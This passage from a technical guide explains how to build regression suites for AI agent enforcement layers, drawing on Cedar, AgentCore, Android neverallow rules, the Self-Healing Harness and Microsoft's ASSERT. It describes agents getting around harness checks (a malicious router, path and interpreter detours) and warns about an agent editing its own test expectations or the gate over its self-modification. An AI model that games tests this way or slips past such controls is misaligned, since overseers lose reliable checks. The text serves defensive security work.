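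### How far the results carry

All the trials used GLM-5.2 as the agent's model. A model that follows fewer planted instructions would probably have lower attack figures with a setting off, so the setting would have less to prevent. A more capable model might find more ways around a list. The tasks ran in containers with simulated services, and the researchers wrote or adapted both the tasks and the attacks.

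How well security settings perform in a test depends heavily on the choice of attacks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode against a malicious router, a service that relays traffic between an agent and its model. None of the permission settings it tried stopped any of the attacks. Requests for automated review passed through the same router, so the attacker also controlled the route to the reviewer. The router is therefore part of the trusted computing base for any rule that depends on such a review.

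That paper also found that Claude Code enforces the read-only limit in its plan mode through the prompt. Codex's read-only mode is a sandbox setting. The survey puts plan modes and read-only sandboxes in the same category, but of the two, only the prompt leaves the model in the trusted computing base for that rule.

The six harnesses are not typical of the 40, because Zhu and colleagues chose those with at most one mechanism rated absent or unresolved. The other products may offer fewer protections or document them less well. The trials also changed one setting at a time, so they don't show how settings work together. For example, an allowlist and a sandbox together might stop attacks that get past either one alone.

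The survey describes the products as of 31 August 2026, but some of its evidence was older. For Claude Code, the researchers read an unofficial copy of the source code of version 2.1.88. They rated auto-approval as off by default, but Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anyone using the survey to choose settings should first check the defaults in their installed version.

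## How to build a regression suite for an enforcement layer

Trials like those in HarnessSecurity-Bench are too slow and expensive to repeat after every code change. A developer who releases frequently needs a regression suite, a collection of tests with fixed expected results that a computer can rerun after each change. Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the right answer, and nobody can do that by hand for thousands of inputs. Amazon's developers solved this problem for Cedar, a language for access rules, by writing the program under test twice.

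### Cedar: checking production code against a proved model

A Cedar policy is a set of rules that permit or forbid actions. The authorization engine allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and it refuses everything else. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) places this engine in the trusted computing base of every application that uses it.

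One version of the engine is a 1,673-line model, written for clarity in Lean, the language used for Agenra's core. The other is the production code, 15,693 lines of Rust with optimizations, error messages and a parser that the model lacks. The developers proved properties of the model, for example that a matching forbid rule always takes precedence and that the order of the rules does not affect the decision. But as with Agenra, the proofs apply only to the program they were written about, so they do not cover the production code.

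They connect the two with differential testing. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, both versions process them, and any difference in the answers reveals a bug. For parts without a model, such as the parser, they use property-based testing, which checks a general rule on random inputs. For example, printing a policy and parsing it again must give back the same policy.

| Method | What it examined | Bugs found |
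|---|---|---|
| Proof | The model of the validator, which checks policies for errors before use | 4 |
| Differential testing | Production code against the model | 10 |
| Property-based testing | Production code against general rules | 11 |

One difference was that the Rust code accepted network addresses with numbers written in base 8, and the model did not. Mismatches of this kind let commands past the checks in Mistral Vibe and Roo Code. A difference does not show which version is wrong, though. In another case, the model incorrectly rejected a valid address.

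Proof and testing also found different bugs. One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs, and random testing had missed it because the generator was extremely unlikely to produce such an input. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their tests missed. In three cases, the tests never called the function containing the bug. In three more, the generator produced only well-formed policies and schemas, but triggering the bug required a malformed one. In the last three, the generator never happened to produce an input that triggered the bug.

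The quality of the random inputs matters as much as their number. An early generator reached every line of the code under test, but 35.5% of the rule conditions it produced were just "true" or "false" and tested almost nothing. A better generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

The team runs each random test for six hours a day. It also saves a small set of the generated inputs with each version, and developers rerun them whenever they change the code. This caught several bugs in new features before the daily run would have found them.

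A company without Lean experts can use most of this method. A slow, simple version of the invoice assistant's folder rule takes perhaps ten lines of code, and a computer can compare it with the production check on millions of paths. Both versions may still contain the same misunderstanding of the policy, especially if the same person wrote them.

### How Amazon uses Cedar for agents

AgentCore, the agent platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies and refuses any call that no policy permits. This feature became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, so a company still has to close the other routes that guardscope measured.

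Cedar also lets a developer compare two versions of a policy without running them on sample requests. A program turns both versions into logical formulas, and a solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the versions are equivalent.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a policy that lets a shop's agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contains a limited-edition product. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only if the order also exceeds 200 items. This loosens the policy, even though it adds a condition. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old policy refused, and a comparison of the two versions labels the change "More permissive".

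Agenra's certificates address the opposite concern. They show that everything the old policy allowed still works. If Allow(*P*) is the set of requests that policy *P* allows, a security check on an edit from *P* to *P′* needs

Allow(*P′*) ⊆ Allow(*P*).

When this fails, a person has to confirm that the company wants the new permissions.

#### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Plain Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot express a spending limit. AWS added a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these rules. A developer who uses these rules therefore has to rely more on tests.

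An example from AWS makes a good test case. A policy caps an agent's transfers at $5,000, and the agent submits three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none have completed yet. If it adds up requested transfers, it refuses the third. A test that submits the transfers one after another would not reveal the first rule's fault.

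AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the calling program chooses the session identifier and that a new session starts with an empty history, so a limit of five calls per session does not limit the total number of calls. Adding or updating a history rule also ends the open sessions. A test should have the agent use most of its allowed calls, update the policy, start a new session and check whether the agent can make the full number of calls again. If the company wants a daily limit, it needs a counter outside the session.

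### Android's rules about what a policy must never allow

Comparing a policy with its last version can miss a permission that has been wrong from the start. Android developers also check each policy against a fixed list of permissions that no version may grant.

Android phones use SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that refuses any access the phone's policy does not explicitly allow. Phone makers add rules for their own software, and a careless addition could allow access that the standard policy denies. A `neverallow` rule guards against this. It is a condition on the policy itself, met only if no rule in the policy grants the named access. Unlike a `forbid` rule in Cedar, it has no effect while the phone runs. One example in the Android Open Source Project's guide for manufacturers prevents most system processes from being granted permission to run code stored outside the system partition,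 so that the check of that partition at startup remains meaningful.

Developers test these rules at two points. When they build the policy, the compiler rejects any version that breaks a `neverallow` rule, according to a comment in Google's policy source. Later, a compatibility test copies the policy from the running phone and checks it against each rule, as the Android Open Source Project's test code shows. Because this test checks the policy in use, it can detect when a phone has loaded a different policy from the one its developers checked.

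Android also limits how developers can skip the checks. The build system change *Improve neverallow error messages and allow disabling them on userdebug builds* added a switch that ignores violations. The switch works only in developer builds, and a phone cannot pass the compatibility tests with it on.

For the invoice assistant, a company could write similar assertions that no version of the policy lets the agent write to the policy file, and that none permits an attachment without approval. These assertions are quick to check, but they cover only the policy, so they cannot catch a mail connector that ignores a refusal.

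### A suite for the invoice assistant

The invoice assistant's policy limits it to one folder, company addresses and approved attachments. To test this, a developer installs the real enforcement layer in a disposable environment with invented files and dummy passwords. A test mail server records everything it receives, and a kernel sensor like the one in guardscope records which files the tools open. Both run outside the control of the agent and the enforcement layer.

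No model takes part. Each test submits prepared tool calls and compares the results with the expected ones:

```
for each test in the suite:
    env = install(release, company_settings)
    stop with an error unless env refuses a known forbidden call
                          and allows a known permitted call
    observer.start(env)
    verdicts = []
    for each step in test.steps:        # a tool call, an approval or a fault
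        carry out the step
        if the step is a tool call, add its verdict to verdicts
    wait for background work to finish
    effects = observer.stop()
    pass only if verdicts == test.expected_verdicts
             and effects  == test.expected_effects
```

The check before each test waits for a refusal, as guardscope does, and also makes a permitted call, because a layer that refuses everything would otherwise pass most of the suite. The last line requires an exact match, so an extra message fails the test even if the expected one also arrives.

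| Group | Steps | Expected verdict | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Read an invoice | Allow | The tool opens that file |
| Verdicts | Read /work/payroll/may.csv | Refuse | The file stays closed |
| Effects | Mail a colleague | Allow | One message with the same recipient and text |
| Effects | Mail an outsider | Refuse | No message |
| Routes | Put the outsider in the CC field, or use a mailing list that includes the outsider | Refuse | No message |
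| Routes | Reach the payroll file through a link, or through a path containing ".." | Refuse | The file stays closed |
| Tampering | Write to the policy file, the approval record and the log | Refuse | All three stay the same |
| Failure | Stop the monitor, then mail a colleague | Refuse or no answer | No message |
| Failure | Disconnect the address directory, then mail a colleague | Refuse | No message |
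| Approval | Approve a message with an attachment, then send it twice | Allow, then refuse | One message |
| Approval | Approve a message, replace the contents of the attached file, then send it | Refuse | No message |
| Upgrade | Upgrade an installation that has old settings, then send an unapproved attachment | Refuse | No message |

The expected results come from the company's policy, because the old release may also have defects. Running the suite on both releases shows which failures are regressions.

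The observer's task should be as simple as possible. Singh and Srinivasa's detector had to recognize secrets, and it missed some. Here the forbidden calls should produce no message at all, so a mail server only has to record whether one arrives, without interpreting its contents.

The routes test the property the company wants instead of one particular call. No mail should reach an outsider, whichever field or mailing list carries the address. When a release adds a field or a tool, the developer should add a row for each forbidden effect it could cause.

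The developer should run the tampering tests with the agent's own identity and tools. Tests run from an administrator's account might succeed where the agent would fail, or use a route the agent does not have. After each attempt, the developer should restart the layer and check the effective configuration, since several published defects took effect only after a restart.

The failure tests have to use a call that the layer would normally allow. If a forbidden call fails after the monitor stops, something else, such as the mail server, may have refused it. If an ordinary message to a colleague also fails, the assistant depends on the monitor.

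The approval tests check that a person's consent covers one exact message. An example in AWS's documentation shows why these tests should include a repeated message. The example rule permits a sale of shares if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. The rule doesn't mark the approval as used, so a second identical sale within the hour would also match it.

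The upgrade test has to start from an existing installation with the company's real settings. A fresh installation would use the new defaults and setting names, so the test could pass even if every existing customer had lost the approval rule. Like the Android compatibility test, the upgrade test should read the settings from the running system.

### Working through one regression

Suppose a developer wants to speed up the file tool. The old release resolves each path to the file it really leads to, then checks whether that file is inside the folder /work/invoices. The new release skips this work and checks only whether the text of the path begins with `/work/invoices`:

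```
old:  allow if is_inside(resolve(path), "/work/invoices")
new:  allow if starts_with(path, "/work/invoices")
```

The company also has a folder called /work/invoices-old, which the policy does not mention. Its name begins with the same 14 characters, so the new release lets the agent open it.

The next table includes two plausible repairs. One adds a slash to the end of the prefix, and the other resolves the path first but still compares text without the slash. The assistant's working directory is /work/invoices, so the short path in the second row is a legitimate request.

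| Path in the tool call | Policy and old release | New release | With a slash added | Resolved, then prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /work/invoices/acme.pdf | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| acme.pdf | Allow | **Refuse** | **Refuse** | Allow |
| /work/payroll/may.csv | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| /work/invoices-old/acme.pdf | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse | **Allow** |
| /work/invoices/../payroll/may.csv | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | Refuse |
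| /work/invoices/may.csv, a link to the payroll file | Refuse | **Allow** | **Allow** | Refuse |

The bold results are wrong. A suite with only the first and third rows would pass, even though it includes both a permitted and a forbidden file. The full paths through "..", the link and the neighbouring folder all fail on the new release. If the suite tested only the neighbouring folder, the added slash would appear to fix everything, but the payroll file would still be accessible through ".." and the link. A correct repair resolves the path and then compares whole folder names.

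Most of the suite still passes on the new release because the tests for recipient checks, approvals, the stopped monitor and the upgrade do not involve the changed line. A summary might show that 90% of the tests passed, but any one of the failures is enough to stop the release.

In one of the tampering tests, the agent tries to write to the policy file through a path that begins with /work/invoices and then leaves the folder. The new release gives the wrong verdict and allows the call, but the file stays the same because it belongs to another user account and the operating system refuses the write. The developer should treat this as a failure too, because only one of two protections still works.

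The layer's own log would not have revealed the problem, because it would contain a normal entry for each file, recording that the path had passed the folder check. A coverage measurement like guardscope's would also stay the same, because every call still reaches the check.

### How many random tests are enough

The suite contains routes that someone thought of. Random inputs can find others, and simple arithmetic shows how many a developer needs. If a defect appears on a fraction *p* of independent random inputs, the chance that *n* inputs reveal it at least once is

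1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a defect affects a fraction *p* = 0.001 of inputs, the chance that *n* = 3,000 tests all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding it. For a defect that affects one input in a million, a million tests have a 63% chance of finding it, and three million have a 95% chance. Running that many tests is practical when each check takes a few microseconds, which is one reason to test the decision code separately from the slower tools around it.

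*p* depends on the generator as much as on the defect. Suppose a generator builds paths by picking each character at random from a set of 40. The chance that a path begins with the 14 characters of `/work/invoices` is 1 in 40¹⁴, or about 4 in 10²³, so in practice it would never find the prefix regression. A generator that starts from the permitted folder and adds a few letters to its name one time in ten has *p* = 0.1, and 29 tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding the regression. Disselkoen and colleagues improved Cedar's generator in a similar way, by having it produce requests that refer to the data and rules it had just created.

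The formula assumes independent inputs, so 3,000 generated variations of the same ordinary path provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent inputs would.

### Why replay tests come first

With a model in the loop, a developer gives the agent tasks and lets it choose its own tool calls. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the highest failure rate *q* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 runs,

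*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Each run may need minutes and many calls to a model, whereas a replay test takes seconds at most.

Even that bound is weak evidence about the enforcement layer if the model rarely attempts anything forbidden. If it does so in only 2% of runs, the 300 runs contain about six attempts. If the layer refuses all six, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate per attempt is still 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. Replay tests can submit 300 forbidden calls directly, so each one tests the layer.

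Model-driven runs are also a poor way to compare two releases. If the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in 300 runs rises from three to six, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. If the layer is deterministic, a replay test that changes from "refuse" to "allow" shows a difference between the releases without any statistical analysis.

A developer should run the replay tests first and stop if any fail, because there is little point in paying for hundreds of model runs on a layer already known to be broken.

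Model-driven tests add cases the developer did not think of. Qwen Code, for example, found its detour through a permitted interpreter by itself. These runs also show whether the assistant can still finish its tasks and how it behaves after a refusal. When a run reveals a new route, the developer can save its tool calls as a replay test so that the suite covers that route in every later release.

The 1% bound applies only to the model, tasks and attacks in the test. Ten runs of each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent samples of what customers will ask for, and an attacker who keeps trying different texts is not sampling from the test's distribution.

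### Breaking the layer on purpose

A suite that always passes may be testing very little. Mutation testing checks for this. The developer copies the enforcement layer, introduces one fault into the copy, and runs the suite against it. If no test fails, the suite has a gap. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

For the invoice assistant, useful mutants include these:

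| Deliberate fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Skip the path resolver | Payroll file through a link |
| Check only the main recipient | Outsider in the CC field |
| Treat a missing reply from the directory as a match | Directory disconnected |
| Keep an approval valid after use | Approved message sent twice |
| Compare the attachment's name instead of its contents | Attachment replaced after approval |
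| Record a refusal but send the message anyway | Mail to an outsider |
| Ignore the company's settings file | Upgrade with old settings |

The sixth fault leaves every verdict correct, so only the observer can detect it. A suite that compared verdicts alone would miss it.

Replacing the folder comparison with a text-prefix check is another good mutant. The small suite with one permitted file and one forbidden file would miss it, so the developer would know to add tests for the neighbouring folder, the link and the path with "..".

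Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a call must pass both a recipient check and a folder check, and neither has side effects, swapping their order changes no verdict, so no test should fail. Someone has to identify these mutants and exclude them from the score. The score also covers only the faults that the developer or a mutation tool introduced, so a suite that scores 100% can still miss regressions.

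The test equipment needs the same treatment. If the developer disconnects the observer, the suite should stop with an error. If the suite counted an empty record as "no message", every refusal test would pass even with the observer disconnected.

### When to run the suite, and who may change it

The replay tests should run before anyone merges a change to the enforcement code, the policy, the settings, the tool definitions or the placement of the components. Longer random tests can run every night, as Cedar's do. A model-driven round makes sense before a release and whenever the company installs a new model. If a model makes some of the decisions, as Claude Code's classifier does, the replay tests should also run for each new version of that model.

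The suite should also run on a schedule, because the operating system, the mail server and hosted services can change even when the company's code doesn't. It should run against a system with the same versions and settings as the production system.

The agent must not be able to edit the suite or its expected results, for the same reason that a coding agent must not approve its own changes to the enforcement code. If the prefix check makes three tests fail and the agent changes the expected result in each from "refuse" to "allow", those tests will fail when someone later fixes the check. A coding agent can still propose additional tests.

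Smaller edits can have the same effect. Android's `neverallow` rules list the processes they exempt, so someone can weaken a rule by adding a name. Someone can likewise weaken a test suite by adding a list of tests to skip, extending the time limit before a failure counts, or adding a switch that turns failures into warnings. Reviewers should treat these edits as changes to the expected results.

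### Two recent regression gates

A regression gate is a rule that blocks a change if certain tests fail. Two systems from 2026 apply such gates to agents, one to changes an agent makes to itself and the other to changes developers make.

#### Self-Healing Harness: replaying old cases before an agent changes itself

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes new rules for its own instructions after it does badly on a task, and a program outside the agent decides which rules to keep. The program tests a new rule by putting it in force and rerunning up to three sessions that failed in a similar way and up to two sessions with some results worth protecting. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures. It keeps the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and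 no score in any session falls by 0.05 or more.

The gate rejected 383 rules after such reruns. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem that prompted them but had made something else worse. A gate that tested only the original problem would have accepted all 211. This is good evidence for keeping old cases in a suite. The true number of harmful side effects is probably higher, because the gate tested each rule against at most two protected sessions.

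Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. Replay was impossible on one of the three benchmarks, where the gate checked only whether the failure returned in the next three sessions. It did not test for side effects there, and it rejected no rules. The experiment also had no version in which the agent's rules took effect without the gate, so it does not show how much the gate improved the final results.

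Rules that passed individually could still do harm together. In one series of runs, the agent initially scored 0.017 points above an unmodified agent but ended 0.016 points below it, as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further check replays all stored cases under the full set of rules, but it did not prevent this decline. It covers only cases the agent had once failed, and it triggers only if the score on a single case falls by at least 0.05.

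That tolerance is reasonable for task scores, which vary from run to run because the replay uses a live model. It would be wrong for a security property, because no improvement elsewhere makes up for a change that lets one payroll file reach an outsider. The study's scores measure task performance, so a company would have to add the security tests itself, with no tolerance for a forbidden effect.

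The design also assumes that the agent is cooperative and cannot edit the gate, the scoring program or the stored cases. Tayebati and colleagues do not test this assumption. A product using this design would need tampering tests like those in the invoice assistant's suite.

#### ASSERT: turning a requirement into a fixed set of cases

Microsoft's ASSERT starts from a written requirement instead of past failures. In *One requirement, many failure paths*, Microsoft demonstrates it on a bank's support agent, which must verify authorization before it reads or changes the data of any customer or account with a sensitive risk rating. ASSERT generates conversations that test this requirement across different services and levels of pressure, runs them with the real agent, and records the tool calls. A judge then decides from the record whether the agent met the requirement.

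The tests found a failure of complete mediation. The bank's authorization check was correct, but only the deposit service called it. Developers had added the services for loans, brokerage and client records later, without the check.

Microsoft then ran three versions of the agent on a fixed set of 72 prompts. The original broke the requirement in 8% of cases, a version with a stricter prompt in 6%, and a version with a fixed rule for all services in none. None failed on legitimate requests. Even if all 72 prompts tested the forbidden behaviour and were a fair sample of it, the third version's true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. The stronger evidence is that the new rule applies to every service at one common point, which a replay test can confirm without a model.

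Microsoft's second test covered false claims of authority. No data field separates these requests from honest ones, so Microsoft compared a stricter prompt with a classifier on 120 new cases. Both stopped all the forbidden behaviour, but the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter prompt and 27% with the classifier. The classifier's rate was no worse than the original agent's. The two controls would have scored the same on a gate that measured only forbidden behaviour. All these figures come from Microsoft's own demonstration with synthetic cases.

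ASSERT's main strength as a regression gate is its fixed set of cases, which tests a new release on exactly the same requests as the old one. The set needs regular additions, or developers will gradually fit the agent to it. Because ASSERT runs a live model, a single failure may be due to chance. Developers could save the tool calls from each failed conversation and replay them to test the enforcement layer directly.

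ASSERT's judge works from traces of the agent's execution. The traces are useful for diagnosing why a test failed, but the judge could miss any action that the tracing code does not record. A test database that logs every access would provide a record independent of that code.

The published rule also treats a record with no risk rating as "standard" by default and lets the agent read it. A new service that doesn't supply the rating would therefore go unprotected, as the loan service did. The suite should include a sensitive record with no rating, and the expected verdict should be a refusal.
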